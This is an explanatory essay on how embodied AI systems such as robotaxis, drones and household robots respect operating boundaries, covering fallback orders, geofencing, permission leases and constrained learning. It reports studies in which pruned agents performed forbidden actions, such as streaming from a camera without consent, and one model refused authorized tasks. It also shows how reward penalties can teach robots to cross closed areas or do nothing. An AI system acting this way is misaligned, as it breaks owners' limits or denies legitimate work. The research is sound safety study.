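*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's filing with the state utilities commission, uses Waymo's own figures to report that 829 of the company's cars were operating in the outage area and stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. That averages about two stops per car. In 96 percent of cases, the car eventually drove on without anyone retrieving it. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, puts the number of manual retrievals at 63 or more. Its summary also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that appears to confuse stops with cars.

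A few of those stops did serious harm. One car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked the street at the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it to make room for other crews. A third blocked a fire crew on its way to a different fire. A city bus or streetcar was delayed 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes on hold. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes. SFMTA acknowledges that the outage itself caused much of the disruption and that its records were not designed to separate those effects from the cars' effects. Still, the city logged 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

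When one car reaches a dark intersection, stopping to check causes little disruption and is probably wise. The rule failed because hundreds of cars met the same problem at once, and each stop made the next more likely. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some of the cars were blocking one another, so answering one car's request might not help until another had moved. Smith also argues that a car has not reached a minimal risk condition if it pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not. By that standard, a car that stops in a lane to ask for help has not completed its maneuver. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure."

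Suspending the service did not clear the streets either. Waymo suspended it at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. An order to stop taking passengers does not move a car that is already stuck at an intersection. Waymo also told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

Waymo said it had set up the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller outages. In January a representative told state regulators that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing on March 2, Waymo apologized. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that the company took responsibility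 for "communication gaps" and described its main fix, which lets it notify the whole fleet of a regional outage so that cars at dark traffic lights don't need to request confirmation. It also gave its hotline staff more training and began to sort problems by urgency. But SFCTA says the company would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many cars each remote operator handled or when it would have more capacity. Without those figures, the city can't judge whether the hotline could handle an earthquake.

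The main fix eliminates one query the cars used to send, but it does little for a different problem that affects the whole fleet. On November 18, 2026, several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, with more storms on the way, Waymo suspended its entire San Francisco service from 4 a.m. (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Suspending service is also a way of stopping when in doubt, but cars that stop at their depot before a storm don't block anyone.

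In an open letter of July 8, 2026, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), told developers of driverless vehicles that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Some vehicles had blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had driven into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases, and said it would meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions. The letter did not name any companies or give the number of incidents.

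In each of these failures, a car either kept going when it should have stopped, such as by driving past flares into a fire scene, or stayed put when it should have moved, such as by standing in front of an ambulance. A simple rule to stop would prevent the first kind of failure but could cause more of the second. To avoid both, the machine should stay out of the emergency scene, clear the path that others need, and only then stop. A sidewalk robot should therefore finish crossing a street before it waits for help, as long as it can see that the way is clear.

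### How much can a remote operator do?

How quickly a remote operator can help depends on how many robots call at once. If N robots each make r requests an hour, and each request takes s hours to resolve, they create N × r × s hours of operator work every hour. If one operator looks after 20 robots that each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes a minute, the operator has 20 minutes of work an hour and can answer most requests quickly. If snow covers the curbs and each robot asks six times an hour, two hours of work arrive every hour. After one hour, 60 requests are waiting, and a robot that joins the queue will wait an hour.

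Woowa Brothers, the company that operates the food-delivery platform Baemin, announced that its delivery robots in Seoul travel 99.2 percent of their distance without human intervention, and that one remote operator can oversee more than 20 of them, up from two or three at the start (Lee, 2026, *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*). *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own* (Lim, 2026) also attributes the 99.2 percent to the company. No independent study supports these figures.

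Even if accurate, the percentage is a poor measure of behavior at the edge. It is a share of distance, though Lee's headline presents it as a share of journeys. The robots drive about 7,000 kilometers a month, so the remaining 0.8 percent is roughly 56 kilometers. But a robot that waits ten minutes in a crosswalk for help covers no distance, so the wait doesn't lower the percentage. The number of interventions per delivery is a better measure. It has fallen to about one-eighth of its original level, but the company did not say what that level was. Response times would be more useful still, especially those from the worst hour of the worst day.

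Woowa Brothers attributes its gains to no longer having operators watch every robot continuously. The system now gives them a task only when a robot needs help. This lets one person cover many more robots, but the operator hasn't seen what led up to the request and needs time to understand it. Training presumably affects how well people do this. US Senator Markey (2026) investigated remote assistance for driverless cars and found that companies' standards and qualifications for these workers varied widely.

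The event that triggers the requests may also cut the connection. The San Francisco outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo blamed the backlog of requests and did not mention lost connections, but a machine waiting for an answer is stuck in either case. Every request therefore needs a time limit and a fallback that the machine can carry out alone when the time is up.

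A lost connection is worse if the operator has already taken the machine outside its ODD. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* gives the example of a driverless car that reaches a construction site it can't handle. A remote operator guides it in, but then the connection degrades and the operator can no longer control the car. Its automated system wasn't designed to drive or stop safely there. Since nobody can guarantee a perfect radio link, the proposed solution is to allow remote operation only where the vehicle can still perform a minimal risk maneuver by itself, using a system built for that purpose.

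This limit would rule out some of the situations in which companies most want remote help, but construction sites are hazardous. On November 17, 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways because of an "imminent hazard", after what the company called encounters with construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The same limit makes sense for the household robot, which an operator shouldn't steer onto a wet slope if it would slide when the video froze.

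### An order for a delivery drone

Suppose the drone carrying medicine reaches the edge of its area because the airspace ahead is closed. It is 2 kilometers from the pharmacy by the route that avoids the stadium, and it has a 5 m/s headwind on the way back. At a ground speed of 10 m/s, the return takes 200 seconds. Allowing 40 seconds to land and 60 in reserve, it needs enough charge for 300 seconds. There is also a prepared landing site 600 meters away, which at the same speed requires 60 + 40 + 60 = 160 seconds. The drone should use the first fallback whose conditions it meets:

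1. Hover inside the fence for up to 20 seconds, if it has at least 320 seconds of charge. If the airspace reopens, or if software finds another permitted route that the charge covers, continue the delivery.
2. Return to the pharmacy along the checked route, if it has at least 300 seconds of charge and a reliable position.
3. Fly to the prepared landing site, if it has at least 160 seconds of charge and a reliable position.
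4. Land on the nearest clear ground, inside the operating area if possible, and report the location.
5. If it can no longer control its descent, cut the power and open a parachute if it has one, before it drifts toward people.

The drone informs its remote operator at every step, and the operator may choose another option that the charge and the fences allow. But the drone doesn't wait for a reply, because waiting could rule out better options. If it hovered for 20 seconds with 310 seconds of charge left, it could no longer reach the pharmacy with its full reserve.

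If the drone has already drifted into the closed airspace, it should leave by the shortest safe route before it starts on the list. But if it would run out of power or lose control before it got out, finding the emptiest ground within reach matters more than leaving.

### An order for a hospital robot

A hospital robot carries medicine down a corridor and finds that the ward ahead is closed to it. It can wait much longer than a drone, but where it waits matters a great deal. Suppose the corridor is 2.4 meters wide, the robot is 0.6 meters wide and a hospital bed is 1 meter wide. If the robot stops in the middle, it leaves 0.9 meters on each side and the bed can't pass. If it stops against the wall, it leaves 1.8 meters and the bed fits easily. A sensible order would be:

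1. Slow down before the ward entrance and pull over to the wall or into a waiting bay, clear of doors. An order to evacuate the corridor would take precedence over everything below.
2. Tell staff nearby what it is carrying and why it has stopped, and send the same message to the ward and to a remote operator.
3. If nobody answers within a minute, take another permitted route to a staffed handover point.
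4. If there is no such route, return the medicine to the pharmacy and report that it did not arrive.
5. If the robot can't drive safely, stop where it is, keep the medicine locked, switch on its lights and call someone to move it.

The robot should ask a person much sooner than the drone does, because people are close by and it loses little by waiting against the wall. The one-minute limit is only an example. If the drug is urgent, the robot should alert the ward immediately, and a nurse may have to collect the drug. If the robot is supporting a patient, it should hold steady and call for help before it tries to move.

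The last step on the list also needs preparation. In San Francisco, firefighters blocked by a driverless car tried hand signals, then tried to reach the company through the car's speaker. They moved the car themselves only if the company couldn't move it remotely. A nurse moving a patient on a bed doesn't have time for that. The robot should be light enough for one person to push aside and have a brake release that any staff member can find and use.

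## Who may set, change or lift a boundary?

At least five parties can close part of the way between the pharmacy and the patient's bed.

| Who sets the limit | Example | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| The state | No drones over the stadium during the match | The aviation authority |
| The manufacturer | No work in rain above 2 mm per hour | The manufacturer, after new tests or a redesign |
| The operating company | No deliveries after 21:00 | The company |
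| The property owner | No robot in the study | The owner, or someone the owner has named |
| Emergency services | No traffic on a street where a house is burning | The official in charge of the scene |

The simplest way to settle conflicts is to let each party restrict the machine but not lift another party's restrictions. The machine may then go only where all five parties allow it. For example, the patient can invite it to land in the yard but cannot reopen the airspace over the stadium, and the aviation authority can approve the flight but cannot let the machine into the study.

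This rule works as long as each party closes only what it has authority over. Problems arise when a company can veto a flight the state has approved, or when a closure keeps out the rescuers it was meant to help. DJI, a Chinese company with about 70 percent of the world drone market, has had both.

### The fences DJI built

DJI began building geofences into its drones in 2013, when few countries had detailed rules for them. In January 2015, one of its drones crashed in the White House compound. The company then announced an update that would disable its drones within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington and add no-fly zones around more than 10,000 airports, as Kedmey (2015) reported.

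Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* reports that DJI's former blocking system prevented drones from taking off inside a restricted zone and made those approaching from outside slow down and hover at the border. A drone that got in anyway landed automatically, and the pilot could steer it only sideways on the way down. Automatic landing is hard to defend over a crowd or a fire, where a drone should usually leave before it lands.

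DJI's zones did not always match the law. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation warned pilots of this in *Geofencing DJI* (2023) and told them to request any unlock from DJI. In the United States, DJI based its airport zones on an international standard that sometimes differed from the FAA's map. A pilot could get instant approval through LAANC, an automated system for flights in controlled airspace near airports, and still have to wait for DJI to review a separate request by hand. The wait could last hours or days, according to DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025).

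Rescuers also needed DJI to unlock geofenced areas for their drones. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, from the Colorado Center of Excellence for Advanced Technology Aerial Firefighting, offers agencies a sample letter to send to DJI on their own letterhead. A fire department could therefore need the manufacturer's permission to fly over an emergency even if it already had the state's.

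On January 13, 2025, DJI stopped blocking flights in the United States. Its apps began showing FAA data, and the old restricted zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones" (DJI, 2025). A pilot who approaches one gets an alert and decides whether to continue. DJI had made the same change in the UK and several EU countries starting in January 2024. It extended the change to its remaining markets starting on November 17, 2025, and planned to retire the unlock service by early 2026.

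### The collision four days earlier

On January 9, 2025, while the old system was still in place, a DJI drone hit a Canadian "Super Scooper" water bomber with two crew members aboard over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), the pilot, Peter Akemann, admitted that he launched the drone from the top of a parking structure in Santa Monica to look at the damage, flew it at least 2,500 meters toward the fire and lost sight of it. The collision made a hole of about three by six inches in the aircraft's left wing. The FAA had already prohibited drone flights near the fires.

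The plane landed safely, but officials halted all aerial firefighting for 30 minutes, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *Drone company's software will no longer stop flights over wildfires*. The aircraft was out of service for about four days. Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025) reports that Akemann received 14 days in prison, a $9,500 fine and an order to pay $147,000 in restitution. The judge said the act could have brought down the plane.

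DJI switched from blocking to warnings four days after this collision, so the change did not cause it, and it is unclear why the blocking did not prevent it. Akemann's lawyers said that their client had relied on the drone's geofencing and that it had failed, NBC Los Angeles reported, but no court or agency is known to have confirmed this. The drone's zone data may have been out of date. According to the trade site DroneXL, quoted by Hunterbrook Media, a DJI drone could enforce a new temporary restriction only if it had an internet connection before the flight to download it. The fires had started two days before the collision, so a drone that had last connected a week before the collision would have had no record of the closure.

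### DJI's reasons and the objections

DJI mainly argues that the operator is responsible for obeying the rules. It points out that in more than a decade regulators had not required geofencing, and had instead introduced LAANC and Remote ID, a signal that works like a license plate. The FAA confirmed to NBC 7 San Diego that it does not require manufacturers to install geofences. DJI also cited the delays for rescuers and the mismatch with FAA maps.

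DJI rejected suggestions that it was retaliating against US threats to ban its drones, and the European rollout a year earlier supports its account. Its claim in a later post that the system was always "an educational - not an enforcement - tool" is less convincing, because the software could keep the motors from starting.

Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, argued that the geofences were "never going to stop a bad actor" because people could get around them (DroneXL, 2025). Brett Schreiber, a San Diego lawyer, told NBC 7 San Diego that DJI had the technology to stop these flights and was choosing not to. He called a warning "the least-effective option."

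Both sides can cite the drone incursions over the Los Angeles fires. Officials counted 168 in a few days, all before the change, compared with 125 reported over California wildfires from 2018 to 2024. Blocking therefore did not keep all drones out. But the count excludes drones that never took off, so it doesn't show how many flights blocking prevented. It also doesn't separate DJI's drones from other makes.

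Some evidence of prevented flights comes from a former member of a counter-drone team, writing in Commercial UAV News. Dozens of times, the team saw someone inside restricted airspace switching a DJI drone off and on, apparently trying to work out why it wouldn't start. The delay gave police time to reach the pilot before takeoff. The writer agrees with DJI that pilots could unlock or hack the fences and that pilots are responsible for checking the airspace, but still expected more incursions after the change. They also doubt that Remote ID can fill the gap, because some of the technology is limited and many older drones probably don't comply.

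DJI says it saw "no evidence of increased risk" after the change in Europe, but the statement is weak evidence because it includes no incident counts.

### Blocking or warning

Blocking flights into a closed area stops pilots who don't know it is closed. Pilots determined to fly there can often get around the block, and those with permission lose time.

Suppose 1,000 pilots try to fly near the stadium during matches in one season. Of these, 900 don't know about the closure, 80 know and don't care, and 20 work for the police or an ambulance service. If the drones block entry and all 80 bypass the block, there are 80 unlawful flights and 20 delayed lawful ones. If the drones only warn their pilots, no flights are delayed, but there are 90 + 80 = 170 unlawful flights if 90 percent of the uninformed pilots turn back. If 99 percent turn back, there are 9 + 80 = 89.

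So the case for warnings depends heavily on how many people heed them. Welsh told NBC 7 San Diego that well-informed operators "will fly responsibly," and Schreiber plainly disagreed, but neither gave a number. The comparison also depends on how much harm a delay does. Holding up a police drone at a football match for an hour may be tolerable, but holding up a drone searching a burning building for someone isn't.

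The delays are a better argument against DJI's unlocking process than against blocking, because LAANC approvals were instant and DJI's manual review caused the wait. A drone could instead accept a digitally signed approval from the authority that closed the airspace and unlock itself for that flight. For a fire zone, the incident commander would need a way to issue such approvals, and rescue agencies could register their drones beforehand. This would still block uninformed pilots and remove most of the delay for rescuers, but it would cost money, and someone would have to protect the signing keys.

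A warning is also of little use to a drone without a pilot. If a delivery drone receives an alert at the stadium and no one is watching, its software has to either treat the alert as a block or ignore it. Blocking, with a fast and accountable way to unlock, is therefore the better default for embodied assistants. Warnings make more sense where a trained operator is on duty and the zone data is often wrong.

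Both designs still need enforcement. After the collision, the FBI and local agencies formed a team that located drones as soon as they powered on and then went to find the operators. The U.S. Forest Service reports 49 detections and intercepts in a single day over the two largest fires.

### From the pilot to the company

DJI's change returned the decision to the pilot. The FAA's proposed Part 108, the general rule for drone flights beyond a pilot's sight, would move much of the responsibility to the operating company. Ryan reported on December 3, 2026, that the final version had been at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews federal rules for the White House, since July 10. The legal deadline for issuing the rule was December 7.

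According to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the proposal would let a company fly in a broad range of environments without asking the FAA each time, once it has shown that its drones and procedures meet safety standards. The proposal covers most classes of airspace, including around airports, and allows flights over people and within 50 feet of a structure. Each company would need an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators to monitor individual flights.

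Such an approval is much broader than a line around one neighborhood, but it still has edges. For example, the proposal requires drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, but only in Class B and C airspace, which surrounds busier airports, and over the most densely populated areas. A drone without that ability would reach an edge wherever one of those areas began. CSIS objects to using population density here because it predicts how much harm a falling drone could do, but not how likely a drone is to meet another aircraft.

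The company's software would need current maps of all this. A companion proposal, Part 146, would have the FAA oversee the firms that supply such data. That would help with the problem that may have affected the Palisades drone, but only if the drones download the data.

### Two minutes to give the order

California has given emergency officials a faster way to close an area to driverless cars. Section 38751 of its Vehicle Code, reproduced by the legal research service Counsel Stack, took effect on July 1, 2026. It lets an "emergency response official," such as a dispatcher, police officer or firefighter, send the manufacturer an emergency geofencing message. The message identifies the area by address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary means, and includes how long the closure should last. Within two minutes of receiving it, the manufacturer must "issue direction to its fleet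 to leave or avoid the area."

The company has two minutes to send the order, but the cars may take longer to leave. Suppose a message arrives at 14:00:00 and the company sends the order at 14:01:50. A car 600 meters inside the area, moving at 5 m/s, leaves at 14:03:50. If traffic slows it to 1 m/s, it leaves at 14:11:50. The company has met the deadline in both cases, so a fire chief can't count on an empty street at 14:02.

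The California DMV's own publicity, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), says that manufacturers must "direct their fleets to leave the identified areas within two minutes," which could describe either deadline. It also describes a required outcome: cars already inside must exit, and no others may enter. A violation can lead to restriction or suspension of the company's permit.

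Stakeholders objected that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s draft definition of "avoidance area" was inconsistent with the statute and created requirements beyond it. The DMV agreed, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, and rewrote the definition around the manufacturer's duty to issue a direction. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* now defines an avoidance area as a location that officials identify in an emergency geofencing message and that the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid. The direction applies for the initial duration, or for an extended one if the official specifies it.

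The change makes legal sense, since a department can't add duties that the legislature didn't authorize. A company also has much more control over when it sends an order than over how quickly a car gets through a traffic jam. But a company can now meet the deadline by sending the order, even if its cars are still making the scene unsafe. Regulators could partly address this by requiring companies to report when the last car left.

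The statute also lets agencies send messages by any commonly available means and does not say how a company should check that a sender is genuine. A company has 30 business days to give a new agency the information it needs to start sending messages, and it could use that time to set up a secure channel. Without one, someone could clear a street of robots with a false message, or a company could spend its two minutes confirming a message about a real fire.

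The other weak point is the time limit. If a fire chief closes a street for 60 minutes and the fire lasts 90, the street reopens during the fire unless the chief remembers to extend the closure. A safer system would prompt the chief to confirm before it let the cars back in. If nobody sends a closure message at all, the machine has to deal with a cordon that isn't on its map.

### Permissions that run out

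It makes sense for closures to last until someone lifts them, because machines can enter the area once a closure lapses. Permissions to enter should expire unless someone renews them, so that machines are kept out by default.

*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds the second idea into a system of language-model agents that control a smart home. One agent, the root, can issue an "actuation lease," a short-lived authorization for a single kind of action. The lease names the agent that may use it, the device, the permitted operation and range of settings, the reason and the expiry time. It also records the versions of the home's state and the policy that the root relied on. The software that passes commands to each device rejects a command if its lease is missing, expired, out of scope or based on an outdated state.

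In a live test, the researchers restarted an agent and had it resend a command from before the restart, with its old lease. The system rejected all five stale commands and all five expired or invalid leases, and made no false rejections. Ten trials are very few, but the check only compares stored values, so its results should be more predictable than a language model's judgment. The test home had four agents and about ten devices, including lights, speakers and a television. The researchers allowed for agents crashing, but not for an attacker controlling one.

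A light switches on at once, whereas a robot needs time to leave a room. Let L be the length of a lease, d the distance to the exit and v the robot's speed. To be outside when the lease ends, the robot must start to leave d/v seconds earlier, so it can work for only

L − d/v

seconds without a renewal. With a 60-second lease, an exit six meters away and a speed of 0.5 m/s, it can work for 48 seconds.

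The length of the lease also limits how long a revoked permission can stay in effect. If the owner closes the study to the robot while the wireless link is down, a 60-second lease still gets the robot out within 60 seconds, whereas a ten-minute lease could leave it there for ten minutes. But with a short lease, every brief loss of connection interrupts the robot's work. The problem is worse for a delivery drone. If its nearest landing site is 50 seconds away, a 60-second lease gives it ten seconds of useful flight.

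Every permission should therefore state what the machine must do when the permission ends. MAVLink's authorization command has no field for this. If the owner closes the study to a robot while it is carrying hot soup through the room, the robot should take the soup out carefully, not freeze or drop it. A drone whose permission ends in mid-flight needs a route out and enough charge to fly it. On PX4, the operator can't order the drone to leave by sending a new fence, so the operator needs some other command.

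Stored zone data should also have an expiry time. A drone allowed to take off with data up to 24 hours old could enter an area that was closed up to a day earlier. Requiring an update within the ten minutes before takeoff shortens that delay but grounds the drone wherever it has no connection. A company could apply the ten-minute limit near airports, stadiums and active fires, and a looser one over farmland.

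### Approvals that nobody checks anymore

An expiry date has no effect if someone deletes the rule that enforces it. Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026), in *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, studied how this can happen during routine maintenance. Developers give an AI agent a "skill," a set of written instructions for a task such as streaming video from a living-room camera. When they switch to a better model, they may delete instructions that it no longer seems to need. One instruction in the camera skill required consent from every resident, given within the past 90 days and not revoked. If every test case includes valid consent, deleting that instruction doesn't change the test results, so it looks redundant.

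The researchers pruned twelve skills in this way for each of four models. The pruning removed about 95 to 98 percent of the instructions, and the models still completed the authorized tasks used to decide what to cut. Then the researchers made the same requests with one condition broken, such as a missing consent. They counted how often the forbidden action actually happened, mostly in a simulated home:

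| Instructions and checks | Forbidden actions in 432 attempts |
|---|---|
| Full instructions | 38 |
| Pruned instructions | 265 |
| Pruned, with the conditions added back as text | 29 |
| Pruned, with a separate check just before the device | 0 |

The separate check was the only arrangement that stopped every forbidden action, which is a good reason to keep an owner's permissions out of the robot's general instructions. However, when the check was in place but the instructions left out the conditions, one model completed only 27 of 36 authorized tasks, down from 34 with the full instructions. The check blocked none of these tasks. In most of the failures, the model refused before proposing an action.

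A check can also be too literal. A stricter version rejected eight authorized requests because the models had filled in an optional setting that the permission didn't mention. A robot allowed to "bring medicine to the bedroom" could be blocked in the same way if its request also specified which side of the bed. Whoever writes the permission has to decide which details matter.

### A guest asks for a closed room

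Suppose an owner tells a robot to stay out of the study and then leaves home, and a guest asks the robot to fetch a charger from that room. The robot receives both instructions as ordinary speech. If it follows the latest one, it will enter the study against the owner's instruction.

Following the latest instruction works well enough for one person's preferences. A related rule, that an explicit request outranks a schedule, worked in HearthNet. When a scheduled evening routine tried to dim the lights soon after a user had asked for bright ones, the root agent kept the user's setting. But making a recent or explicit request doesn't give the guest authority over the owner's study.

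*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "embodied instruction hierarchy" for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions directly into movements. These models usually receive one instruction and have no protected place for rules. The researchers argue that adding "never enter the study" to the start of the instruction isn't enough, because nothing gives that sentence more authority than the ones after it.

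Their proposal gives the model two separate inputs. The protection input specifies what the robot must preserve, who set that requirement, and who may change it and within what limits. The task input specifies what the current user wants. The robot's observations can trigger a protection or make it more precise, but cannot rewrite it. A check outside the model decides who may change a protection. The guest can therefore legitimately ask for the charger, but the request does not change the rule about the study. The robot can refuse to enter, explain why and offer to ask the owner.

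The same arrangement applies when a guest says, "The owner told me it's fine." The guest is reporting permission, so the robot should confirm it with the owner or someone the owner has named. If the owner agrees, the exception should cover only the study for this errand. Tsai and colleagues stress that an exception for one room must not weaken unrelated protections.

They offer this as a research proposal and have not tested it. They leave open whether a model would keep the two inputs separate after further training, over long conversations or when it converts instructions into movements, especially if the instructions conflict. The robot would also have to know who is speaking, and it may not be able to tell from a voice in the next room. The paper focuses on physical harm and mostly leaves privacy aside, though privacy is often why people close a room.

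The owner, as part of this hierarchy, also needs to plan for emergencies. If someone collapses in the study, a robot that follows its instructions and stays in the hall can't give the help the household needs. The owner could allow it to enter when a person inside calls for help, or name a neighbor who can open any room. Without such an exception, the robot should call the owner and the emergency services at once. It shouldn't make its own exception, because a guest could persuade a robot with that discretion to ignore a boundary.

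Closing a room to the robot can usually require less authority than opening one. A guest who is changing clothes should be able to keep the robot out of the guest room without calling the owner. But if a child can close the hallway, the patient may not get the medicine. Anyone present could therefore close a room for a short time, but only the owner could close the route to the patient. The robot would tell the owner whenever a closure delayed a dose.

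## Can a robot learn to respect boundaries?

In the systems described so far, people write the limits and separate software enforces them. But many robots learn to act through reinforcement learning. They try actions, usually in simulation, and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action. A designer could try to build a boundary into the policy by subtracting reward whenever the robot crosses it.

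Suppose the household robot gains 0.6 units of reward by taking a shortcut through the study, and the penalty for entering is 0.5. The robot still gains 0.1 overall, so it learns to take the shortcut. Raising the penalty to 0.7 keeps it out until the hallway is crowded one evening and the shortcut is worth 0.8. A very large penalty causes a different problem. If the penalty is 100 and the robot has a 1 percent chance of drifting through the study door whenever it uses the hallway, the average penalty per trip is 1 unit. That may exceed the reward for the delivery, so the robot could learn to stay on its charger.

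### A limit on the average

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer set a limit on violations instead of guessing a price. Training looks for the policy that earns the most reward while expected violations stay at or below a limit d:

maximize E[Σ γ<sup>t</sup> r<sub>t</sub>] subject to E[Σ γ<sup>t</sup> c<sub>t</sub>] ≤ d.

E is the average over many runs, r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t, and c<sub>t</sub> is the cost, for example 1 when the robot enters the study and 0 otherwise. The discount γ, usually just below one, makes later steps count less.

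The usual way to solve this is to combine the two parts into one expression, called the Lagrangian:

min<sub>λ≥0</sub> max<sub>π</sub> E[Σ γ<sup>t</sup>(r<sub>t</sub> − λc<sub>t</sub>)] + λd,

where π is the policy. The multiplier λ is again a price per crossing, but now training adjusts it. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give a simple rule for this. After each round of training, software adds η × (measured violations − d) to λ, where η is a step size, and never lets λ fall below zero.

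In the study example, let λ start at 0.5, with d = 0.01 and η = 0.2, and ignore the discount. The robot crosses in every run, so λ rises by 0.2 × 0.99 to 0.698. At that value the robot scores better by staying out, so it stops crossing. Violations are then below the limit, so λ falls by 0.002 per round until it drops under 0.6 and the robot crosses again. Once the cycle settles, the robot crosses in one round out of every hundred. Kim and colleagues' algorithm returns a policy chosen at random from all rounds, so in a long training run the result would cross about 1 percent of the time, as the formula allows. Real training changes a policy more gradually, but *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) also lists such oscillation among the method's weaknesses.

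A limit of 0.01 crossings per run permits one crossing in a hundred runs, or ten crossings in one run out of a thousand. A fleet that made 5,000 deliveries a day could enter closed rooms 50 times a day and still comply. Discounting loosens the limit further. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a crossing at step 200 counts as 0.13 of a crossing, so the robot could cross then in 7 percent of runs. Setting the limit d to zero removes the allowance in the formula, but training can only estimate the average from a finite number of runs.

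### What safety training has achieved so far

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied constrained reinforcement learning to vision-language-action models. In simulated homes, a robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The researchers compared their method with training on task reward alone and with training on task reward minus violations. The table gives the success rate, followed by the average number of violations per run.

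| Training | Find | Pick up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 82.2%; 12.4 | 91.2%; 7.1 | 60.5%; 43.4 |
| Violations subtracted from reward | 75.0%; 4.8 | 91.8%; 7.5 | 45.0%; 18.2 |
| Constrained | 86.5%; 1.9 | 92.8%; 0.4 | 63.7%; 8.1 |

Constrained training reduced total violations by 84 percent compared with task reward alone, without making the robot worse at its tasks. The simple penalty reduced violations on two of the tasks but also lowered success on both. In scenes designed to make the task nearly impossible, the robot with constrained training averaged 2.2 violations per run, against 71.7 for the robot trained on task reward alone.

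Still, eight violations per run is a lot if the robot enters a closed room each time. The researchers had set the limit at 20 percent of the violations that task-only training produced, or about 2.3 per run for finding objects.

Zhang and colleagues counted a violation when the robot got stuck in a corner, hit an object that had gone out of view, damaged a fragile item, knocked down a precariously placed object, or touched dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. They did not count entering an unauthorized area. A designer could add a penalty for entering a room, but the off-limits room differs between homes and may change from one evening to the next, so training would have to vary the limit and tell the robot which one applied. Varied training also matters for the hazards they did count. When they trained the robot in one-room scenes without the special hazards, its violations in the finding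 task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 per run.

Tayal and Nambi tried to reduce the remaining violations by changing how training measures safety. Their method estimates the worst safety margin the robot will reach from its current state if it acts as safely as it can. A long run of safe steps therefore can't offset a collision. Training improves only task performance in states where the estimate is comfortably positive, and only safety in all other states.

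Tayal and Nambi tested their own method and retested SafeVLA on five simulated benchmarks. Their method had lower violation costs than SafeVLA on all five, for example 5.50 compared with 8.98 on finding and picking up an object. They report an average reduction of 57 percent, but the reductions in their results table average 47 percent. They counted a run as successful only if the robot reached its goal without any violation. Their robot succeeded in 49 percent of the find-and-pick-up runs, compared with 34 percent for SafeVLA. The safety scores that guided training came from a vision-language model and were based on things like how close the nearest obstacle was and how much room was left to maneuver, but not on whether the robot was permitted to be in a place.

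Other recent work also focuses on physical hazards. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains models on futures predicted by a video model and penalizes collision risk. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checks for excessive contact, disturbed objects, unstable grips and contact between a robot's own parts. Fifteen models completed more than 90 percent of their tabletop tasks, but 18 to 28 percent of their runs were unsafe. In kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 percent of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule. The benchmark's rules are in Signal Temporal Logic, so a rule such as "never enter zone K" would be easy to add.

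A robot that has learned to stay out of the study in one home might not do so in another. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) found that changes to a scene's layout or appearance reduced safety far more than ordinary changes in wording. This suggests testing a learned boundary with the furniture moved and the lights dimmed, as well as with the instruction rephrased.

### Taking the forbidden action away

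*VLSA* (2025) argues that safety training alone provides no explicit mechanism for enforcing a boundary while the robot works. Shielding provides one by removing forbidden actions before the policy selects an action. It resembles a safety filter, but it usually works on a list of possible actions instead of adjusting a continuous command.

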